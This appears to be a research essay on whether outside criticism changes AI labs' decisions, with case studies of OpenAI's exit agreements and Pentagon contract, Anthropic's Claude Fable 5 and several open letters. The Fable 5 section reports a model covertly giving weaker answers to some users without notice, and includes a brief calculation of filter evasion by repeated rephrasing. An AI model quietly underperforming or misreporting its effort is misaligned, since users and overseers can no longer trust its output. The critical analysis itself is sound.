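All of this research on companies has the same weakness, which is that nobody chose the campaigns' targets or dates at random. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (Gary King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes an experiment that did randomize the dates of news stories. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and, from 2014 to 2016, asked groups of them to publish articles on approved subjects on randomly assigned dates.

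A set of articles led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the following week, or 62.7% of a normal day's volume. This implies a normal volume of about 21,000 posts a day, or 147,000 a week, so discussion over the whole week rose by about 9%, which is a lot for a few small outlets.

Choosing publication dates at random separates the effect of a story from the effect of the events around it. Editors usually run stories about immigration when something has happened at the border, and people would have talked about that anyway. When the dates are random, important events are just as likely in weeks without a story as in weeks with one, so their effects cancel out over many repetitions.

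If a coin flip decided whether a critic's essay about a lab came out this month or next, security incidents, model launches and new laws would be equally likely in either month, and the critic couldn't wait until the lab was about to act. If labs then changed their policies more often in the months with essays, and there were enough months to rule out luck, the essays would have to be the reason.

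What King and colleagues measured was conversation, though. They didn't test whether Congress or any company did anything differently as a result.

Researchers can sometimes use a historical event in place of random assignment. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* uses the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, after which many people around Liverpool stopped buying the *Sun* because of how it covered the disaster. Their boycott had nothing to do with Europe, so researchers could use it to study how the paper's long campaign against the European Union affected opinion. A rough equivalent for AI labs would be to compare how they responded to letters published on quiet news days and to letters that an unrelated disaster pushed out of the news. There may be too few such letters to learn much.

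### Opinion pieces and the people who read them

Commentators mostly write arguments. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested whether arguments persuade people in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). They randomly assigned people to read a newspaper opinion piece or to be in a control group, then asked for their views on policy issues, including a flat tax, Wall Street, veterans and the rail company Amtrak. One sample was 3,571 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other was 2,181 people whom the researchers classed as elites.

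Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which recalculates the results from the original data, gives the average effect as 0.52 standard deviations for the online sample and 0.28 for the elites. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile, and 0.28 to about the 61st. The effects of individual pieces ranged from 0.10 to 0.70, and the piece on veterans had no significant effect on the elites' main answers.

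About half of the op-eds' effect on readers' views faded within ten days, but little more faded by day 30, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018). Only 1,358 of the 2,181 elites answered the follow-up survey, so the lasting effect on elites is less certain.

The researchers also found little evidence that the pieces changed the elites' views on other subjects. Of the 12 such effects they tested, only one was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. An essay that convinces readers that labs should publish their test results probably won't also convince them that labs should stop training.

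These are large effects for a few minutes' reading. But the participants read what the researchers gave them, while busy people choose what to read and often choose writers they agree with. Most participants had also probably not thought much about Amtrak before, but a lab's chief executive has heard the arguments about AI safety for years and has a large financial stake in the question. The study's elites have more in common with the people around the chief executive, such as newer employees, board members and government officials. If essays influence a lab by persuasion, they may well do it by persuading these people first.

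### Why the experiment is hard to repeat on AI labs

In slides about the news experiment, Gary King (2019) lists spillover among the usual obstacles to this kind of research, because one story may reach every potential subject. Spillover would be a severe problem in a study of AI labs, since staff at all of them read the same essays and the labs copy one another's policies. An essay aimed at OpenAI could change what Anthropic does, and comparing the two labs would then make the essay look less effective than it was.

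There are also too few labs. The earlier illustration put the chance that a lab would happen to grant a particular demand within 30 days at about 3%. Suppose that a public statement doubled this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need roughly

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.03)² ≈ 745

lab-months with a statement, and as many without. Five labs supply 60 lab-months a year, so the experiment would take about 25 years. If a statement raised the chance from 3% to 30%, the same formula gives about 26 lab-months in each group, and the experiment would take less than a year. Only a huge effect would be detectable in time to be useful.

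Critics would also have to cooperate, and few former employees who had learned of something dangerous would or should agree to keep quiet for a month because a coin came up tails. If a lab found out about the experiment, it could dismiss every statement as part of a test.

A more practical experiment would measure something that happens often, such as how many of a lab's employees publicly discuss a subject in the week after an article about it. This would test only the first step in how an article could influence a lab's decisions, but it would take far fewer years.

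### What carries over to AI labs

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that companies respond to public criticism by working on their image. Labs also have communications staff and reputations to protect, and they often announce new safety measures, so it would be surprising if they didn't do the same.

New information also seems likely to matter more than repeating a known complaint. King summarises his work with Soule as showing that protests hurt share prices more when they revealed something unexpected. The leading labs are already among the most discussed companies in the world, so investors and employees learn little from another famous scientist warning about extinction and more from a former employee with evidence that a lab skipped a test.

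The share-price results are harder to apply to AI labs. Anthropic was privately held for most of the period since 2023, so it had no daily share price for critics to affect. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so investors might barely notice a dispute over a safety framework.

Staff probably have more influence over AI labs than over the retailers and restaurant chains that activists usually boycott, because a leading researcher who resigns in protest is harder to replace than a cook and may join a rival. Google employees used this influence in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. None of the studies above measured staff influence. Share prices fell more after protests about labour issues, but this is weak evidence at best, because those protests were about how companies treated workers, and AI researchers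 who object to a safety policy usually have a different complaint.

The labs' leaders also differ from most boycott targets in that they share some of their critics' fears. In the bargaining model, this makes giving in easier, because the leaders get something they partly wanted anyway. Modest pressure could then be enough, although it might only bring forward a decision that was already likely. But leaders who share the fear can still reject the proposed remedy. If Anthropic's leaders believe their own argument against pausing unilaterally, public pressure has to overcome a moral objection as well as a commercial one. Toyota's executives presumably had only commercial objections to withdrawing an advertisement.

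Many of the boycotts in King's sample concerned particular products, advertisements or sponsorships, which a company can drop without falling behind its competitors. Halting training would be a much larger concession, so his 37% shouldn't be taken as the chance that a lab will give in to its critics. Without a comparison group, the figure is also weak evidence that boycotts cause companies to concede. At the illustrative rate of 0.4 matching changes a year, a lab that ignored every letter would still make the requested change within a year for 33% of them (1 − exp(−0.4)).

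## Reversals within days of public criticism

A few times since 2024, an AI lab has reversed a decision within about a week of a public outcry. Remembered successes aren't enough to estimate how often criticism works, but these cases are easier to investigate than slow changes because there is little time for something else, such as a new law or a long board review, to cause the reversal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024

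In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the team working on how to control superhuman AI. Former colleagues who might have explained the departures kept quiet. On Friday 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article in Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. Those who signed it promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, had publicly confirmed that he gave up a huge sum by not signing.

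OpenAI backed down in stages. After the article appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources took this to be a new policy. On Saturday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote on X that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about it, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

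Piper then published a second article, using company documents. OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one of them consulted a lawyer instead, the company told him it could stop him selling his shares, according to the extracts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI released most former staff from their promise not to disparage the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people it had promised not to disparage in return.

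OpenAI maintained that it had already been fixing the problem. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) reports the company's claim that it noticed the terms in February and began updating its documents in April. Mowshowitz also points out that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed papers containing the old terms as late as 29 April, and that Altman's signature was on the documents that gave OpenAI its unusual power over the shares.

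Even if the plan was real, it would explain only the new paperwork for people who left later. On Saturday Altman offered to help former employees who came to him, and by Thursday the company was writing to them unprompted. There is no sign that OpenAI planned to write to them before the first article, so Piper's reporting very probably caused the release, though it may only have hastened the new paperwork.

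Piper had an advantage over most commentators because she was telling OpenAI's employees something they didn't know about their pay. Much of it came as equity, and many had assumed that nobody could take away their vested shares. Employees raised concerns after the article, according to Bloomberg, and some objected to the link between their shares and their silence. Kokotajlo also deserves some of the credit. Mowshowitz suggests the arrangement would still have been working if Kokotajlo had signed like everyone else.

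The release was less complete than it sounded. Mowshowitz doubted that it was legally binding, because it came as a message rather than a new contract, and OpenAI wrote only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms. The company also still controlled who could take part in its tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares. Former employees who still held shares therefore had a reason to avoid criticising the company.

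The exit agreement silenced the people best placed to report whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments, so it mattered to those commitments even though it was not one itself.

### OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February and March 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic broke off contract talks on 27 February 2026, and within hours Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Earlier that week he had publicly backed Anthropic's position on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many of his employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

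OpenAI claimed that its contract contained the same limits, but critics soon found a gap. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. According to press reports collected in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic's talks had failed mainly because it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on such data.

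OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) included extracts from the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Transformer objected that data that anyone could buy might not count as private, and that almost any rule might be enough for the monitoring to count as constrained.

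Events then moved quickly:

- Saturday 28 February: OpenAI published the extracts, and Altman took questions on X that night, conceding that the deal "was definitely rushed". Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app reportedly rose by 295%, to almost four times the usual number.
- Over the weekend: Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had accused his employer of "window dressing". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, acknowledged that the company could not prevent an agency from buying commercial datasets.
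- Monday 2 March: Altman told employees, and then the public, that OpenAI was adding an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data. He admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".
- Tuesday 3 March: Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it.

Altman had reopened the contract himself by approaching the Pentagon official Emil Michael. He explained that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote more bluntly that over the weekend it had become clear that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Companies don't usually like to admit on Monday that a contract they signed on Friday was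 defective, so these admissions are fairly good evidence that the outcry caused the amendment.

It is much harder to say whose outcry it was. Customers were leaving, although we would need to know how many usually leave to judge the size of the loss from a 295% rise. Staff were at least as pressing a problem. Altman's apology began as an internal post, and Kahn thought part of the weekend's public defence seemed aimed at OpenAI's employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views that he personally did not think the deal "was worth it" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

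The amendment replaced "private information" with a phrase that covered commercially acquired data, which lawyers and policy writers had been asking about. Probably few of the people who deleted the app in anger were asking for that change. They presumably wanted OpenAI to abandon the contract, or disliked the company's timing. A reasonable reading is that staff and customers made OpenAI need a concession, while its expert critics influenced which one it chose.

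The demand predated those critics, though. Anthropic had just lost a contract over it, as the press had reported. Without any outside commentary, OpenAI would still have faced a rival that was visibly losing business over its principles and employees who had signed a letter supporting that rival.

The Pentagon had its own reason to agree to the added language, which let it portray Anthropic as unreasonable. One of its officials told Axios that the language showed the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance. Criticism may explain why OpenAI asked for the change, but the Pentagon might have refused if it had had less to gain at the time.

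### Whether the new wording bound the Pentagon

Under the amendment, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second clause records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data the department has bought. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called the change a significant improvement in the surveillance terms. He added, Nolan reported, that it did not address autonomous weapons and did not claim to.

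Other lawyers and former officials distrusted qualifiers such as "intentional". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called that word a "get out of jail free card". The article cites the 2013 testimony of James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who denied under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, adding "not wittingly". Edward Snowden's leaks soon showed that it did so routinely. Agencies also consider it lawful to collect Americans' data incidentally while spying on foreigners, and a ban on deliberate surveillance might not stop that practice.

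Altman also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. That exclusion is not in the two clauses OpenAI published, and OpenAI describes it as something the department "affirmed". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said OpenAI could settle the question only by releasing the contract. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from publishing the whole text because the system is classified.

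OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It might notice a breach because it runs the model on its own cloud systems, with its own filters and security-cleared staff involved. However, Altman reportedly told employees that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

The amendment therefore gave OpenAI a better argument against surveillance using purchased data than the original text did, assuming both sides signed it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would stop any particular programme. The case is evidence that critics can get a lab to change its wording, but whether they can restrain the Pentagon is unresolved.

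### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. When a user asked for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. According to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Fable 5 itself would answer requests about building frontier language models, but less effectively and without any notice to the user.

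Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's request before the model processed it, nudging the model's internal calculations with "steering vectors", or making small adjustments to the model's parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers began to object within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert argued that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is itself misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter here, as it had for biology and hacking. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy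 Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Goldman reported his complaint that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried.

Anthropic apologised and promised that it would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 visibly. By 11 June it had rewritten the relevant parts of the system card. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it must be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and would block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version to release the model quickly, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff".

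Anthropic can hardly have planned to reverse the policy in the same week that it published it. It might have made the limits visible eventually, since by its own account the hidden version was the one it could build fastest. Suppose there was an even chance of its doing so at some random point in the following year. The chance that it would happen in the first two days would be

0.5 × 2/365 ≈ 0.3%.

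If the outcry gave Anthropic a 30% chance of reversing within two days, the reversal would be about 110 times as likely with influence as without it, or roughly 20 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. The inputs are guesses, but the ratio would still be about 18 if the 30% were 5%.

Other pressures could have contributed. Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing, which gave it a reason to end any embarrassing story quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that its own model had also objected to the hidden limits in interviews during development. But Anthropic considered the central objections resolved and launched the limits anyway, so the objections don't explain why it changed its mind two days later.

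Microsoft separately objected that Fable 5's new safety filters required Anthropic to store users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it found a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model as a result. That dispute continued after Anthropic had given way to the researchers. Microsoft has far more commercial weight than Lambert or Howard, so Anthropic was not simply yielding to whoever could cost it the most money. Storing less data would have weakened the filters for biology and hacking too, whereas showing a notice to a small number of AI developers would not.

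### Whether the Fable 5 reversal loosened a safeguard

Anthropic had presented the hidden limits as a safety measure. It worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe that risk was. The critics suspected a commercial motive, and one section of the revised system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic probably had both motives and was entitled to them. He still considered the secrecy a serious mistake, and wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic fixed it within 48 hours after "a massive negative reaction".

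If the safety argument was sincere, the reversal had a cost. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request, and a developer tries 20 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A visible filter helps determined developers, the people Anthropic most wanted to slow down, because they know at once which attempt succeeded. If the limits were hidden, the same developer would receive 20 plausible answers, about two of them at full strength, and would have to work out which ones to trust.

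The new version is also stricter in that flagged requests no longer reach Fable 5 at all. Anthropic warned that the filters might wrongly flag more requests while it refined them. Honest researchers may therefore face more obstruction than before, but they will know when it happens.

Lambert would dispute that the hidden version was ever safer. He worried that a lab willing to weaken a model secretly for a good reason could later have one secretly manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe. In his view, users' ability to trust the model is part of safety. Whether the critics made the world safer depends on how much the hidden limits would have slowed reckless developers, compared with the damage from teaching everyone else that Claude might be holding back, and nobody has measured either effect.

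Anthropic's apology also left some of the critics' objections unresolved. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of request entirely, and it did not. Howard's complaint about the concentration of power applies to the visible limits as much as to the hidden ones. In an update to his Interconnects essay, Lambert praised the speed of the change but wrote that it did not fully address the loss of trust.

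### A leaked bill and a late signature

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

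The timing makes it likely that the backlash prompted the promise, but it is less clear that the backlash changed what Anthropic wanted. Companies circulate drafts partly to revise them, and by calling the wording imprecise, Anthropic could agree to change the text while keeping the same aim. The test would be whether the rewritten bill leaves laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force, which the promise doesn't settle.

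OpenAI's signature on an open letter about open-weight models is even weaker evidence. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of these models. Microsoft organised the letter, dated 24 July 2026, to discourage the US government from restricting them on safety grounds. The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and describes OpenAI as "a later signer", but doesn't say when or why it signed.

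OpenAI may have joined because its absence from the first list was embarrassing. It may also have agreed with the letter all along and needed time for its lawyers to read it, or Microsoft, a long-standing investor, may have asked it privately to sign. The letter put no new limit on what OpenAI could do. Anthropic faced the same campaign and did not sign. Three days after the letter, it published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

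### What the fast reversals have in common

The six questions for telling influence from coincidence give fairly similar answers for the three main cases.

| Question | Exit agreements | Pentagon contract | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the decision precede the statement? | Perhaps for future paperwork; no sign of it for former staff | No; Altman reopened a three-day-old deal | No; Anthropic had just launched the opposite policy |
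| Does the change match the demand? | Mostly | Yes on bought data, no on weapons | Yes on secrecy, no on the restriction itself |
| What else happened? | Two safety leaders resigned | Staff dissent, lost customers, Anthropic's refusal | Preparations for a stock-market listing |
| What did the lab say? | It was sorry, and was already fixing the problem | The contract had attracted "so much focus" | It had made "the wrong tradeoff" |
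| Did the change last? | Legal force in doubt | Outsiders cannot check | Still in the system card after a further revision on 25 June |
| What did comparable labs do? | No clear comparison | Anthropic had refused to sign without a similar limit | No clear comparison |

The last question is the least useful here, because each dispute concerned a document that only one lab had written. That also makes the other answers more convincing, because there was no security breach to act as a common cause. The critics objected to the lab's own text, which the lab had been content with until other people read it. The main remaining doubt is whether outside commentators, employees or customers persuaded the lab. The evidence that commentators did so is strongest in the Fable 5 case and weakest in the Pentagon case, while Piper's reporting seems to have worked largely by alarming OpenAI's staff.

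Each lab also had a passage that critics could quote in one sentence and that embarrassed it in front of researchers it wanted to keep or recruit. In each case, the critics could name a specific remedy, whether that was releasing the former staff, covering bought data, or showing users a notice.

Above all, the labs gave up little by retreating, as the bargaining model of activism predicts. OpenAI claimed never to have cancelled anyone's shares, so it gave up a threat that had worked mainly because nobody could discuss it. It also kept the Pentagon contract. Anthropic kept its restriction on frontier AI development and changed how it applied to 0.03% of traffic.

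The demands that failed are better evidence for this than the ones that succeeded. OpenAI did not give up control over share sales, publish its Pentagon contract or add new limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not lift its restriction on frontier AI development. In each case the lab was already under pressure, the press was paying attention, and many of the same critics wanted both the concessions it made and the ones it refused. The labs made the concessions that required them to give up less. That was not the only difference, since OpenAI needed the Pentagon's consent to change the contract and said that classification rules prevented it from publishing the text. But if a lab won't make these larger concessions at the height of an outcry, a similar outcry is unlikely to be enough to make it stop training a model.

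## Open letters and campaigns from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's exit agreements and Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 were problems that each lab had created and could correct within days. Open letters usually ask for something larger, such as a halt to training or a change in who controls a company. No lab did what the best-known letter of 2023 asked. In 2025, the signatories of a much less famous letter asked two state attorneys general to act against OpenAI and got part of what they wanted.

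### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its open letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

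The signatories also quoted a statement OpenAI had made a month earlier, that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "That point is now." They were in effect asking OpenAI to act on a commitment, though it was worded so loosely that OpenAI could hardly break it.

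Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total eventually reached 31,810. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the experts who signed, the institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. The study also questions whether these experts agreed with the letter as fully as readers assumed.

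Sam Altman responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April, complaining that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said that OpenAI was not and would not be "for some time" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out.

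OpenAI was already doing part of what the letter asked, apparently for its own reasons. If it had started no larger training run before October, someone who looked only at the outcome could have recorded six months of compliance. But OpenAI never publicly committed to waiting, nobody could verify what it was training, and Altman didn't credit the letter.

No lab announced a pause. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) described an accelerating race between OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and noted that Musk had incorporated his own AI company the same month the letter appeared. Six months after the letter, Albergotti wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

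*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey of 2,407 Americans in which 59% supported a pause, so public opinion was not the obstacle. A poll response has no consequences for a lab, but a lab that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals. The signatories could not guarantee that other labs would stop too.

### The extinction statement and the White House commitments

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading labs signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Altman had criticised the pause letter for its lack of nuance, but that the 22-word statement he signed had hardly more nuance.

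The more important difference was probably that the statement didn't ask the labs to do anything, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run. *Measuring the Machine* reports the criticism that some of the main signatories had the power to bring about a pause themselves. It also quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

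On 21 July seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. These could be read as promises that the government extracted after scientists raised the alarm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a version of this account, from the two letters of 2023 to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States later set up. But it also acknowledges that concern among researchers and the public "does not necessarily translate" into a change of policy.

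The extinction statement can't have started the administration's talks with AI companies, because Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May, nearly four weeks before it was published. The pause letter could have, but the administration was already working on AI before that letter appeared. It had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and its standards agency had issued a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023.

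The contents of the commitments are also weak evidence of influence. The pause letter had recommended watermarking, and the companies promised to watermark AI-generated audio and images. But the letter had also recommended new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, an auditing system and public money for safety research. One match from such a long list is not surprising. None of the companies promised a delay, which was the letter's central demand.

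Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, there would probably have been neither a pause letter nor a White House meeting on 4 May. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave officials, journalists and worried scientists the same reason to pay attention, and the signatories defined their pause by reference to GPT-4. The White House would probably have asked the companies for something even without the letter. The letter may have brought the meeting forward or moved extreme risks up its agenda, but this is hard to check because no comparable country had ChatGPT but no letter.

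In 2025, campaigners cited Altman's signature on the extinction statement as evidence that OpenAI's leaders themselves thought AI could be catastrophic.

### A Right to Warn, June 2024

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the risks they were worried about were not yet illegal. They asked every advanced AI company to adopt four principles.

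| What the signatories asked labs to promise | What labs and lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for making it | OpenAI had released most former staff from such agreements on 23 May. In October 2024 Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns publicly |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI already had an internal hotline. Anthropic set up anonymous reporting of breaches of its scaling policy. California's SB 53 later required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
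| A culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI's 2025 framework gave staff a formal procedure for raising concerns inside the company |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No lab is known to have promised this. SB 53 protects some employees who report to the authorities, but not those who go to the press |

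The two OpenAI changes that most clearly match the letter's requests came before it. OpenAI released former staff from their agreements twelve days before the letter, following Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists the whistleblower hotline among the reforms the company made in the months after its board fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Anthropic made its promise four months after the letter, so the letter could have contributed to it, but so could OpenAI's recent embarrassment over the same kind of agreement.

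The best evidence for the letter's influence is SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. The law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. The signatories had complained that such reports were unprotected. The law is narrower than they wanted, because it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks, and it protects former employees less.

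Axios predicted the day after publication that the letter was "likely to prove as ineffectual as the last one". It argued that labs had raised too much money, and feared their competitors too much, for signatures to change their course. The prediction was right about the pace of development and mostly right about what labs would concede voluntarily. But Axios also mentioned an open letter that had worked, in which nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in November 2023. He was back within days. Those employees were threatening to move to Microsoft, which would have left OpenAI with very little. The thirteen signatories of 2024 made no such threat, and most of them had already left.

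### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and capped investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would become a shareholder and support charitable work in health care, education and science.

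The plan affected OpenAI's safety commitments because the nonprofit was the part of OpenAI legally required to put its mission before profit. OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honour the Charter, including the promise to assist a rival close to building AGI.

Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), dated 17 April, was addressed to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI holds its assets, and Delaware, where it is registered. Both supervise charities in their states. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the Nobel-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They asked the attorneys general to put thirteen questions to OpenAI and stop the restructuring. They also listed safeguards to preserve, many of which Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023,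 and asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

The letter reached the press on 23 April (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Suppose OpenAI had been going to reverse itself anyway at some random point in the year after announcing its plan. The chance that this would fall in the 18 days after the letter's date is 18/365, or about 5%. If the letter had a 25% chance of prompting a reversal in that time, the timing would be about five times as likely with influence as without it. That would be respectable evidence if the letter had been the only thing happening, but several other pressures were already at work:

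- *The attorneys general.* The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter. In October 2025 Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half".
- *Elon Musk.* He was suing OpenAI over the restructuring and had tried to take it over. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend him off. One way of preserving nonprofit control was therefore under discussion two months before the letter.
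- *Other campaigners.* A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April, and a group of former employees filed a court brief in Musk's case two days later. The timing fits their interventions nearly as well as it fits the letter.

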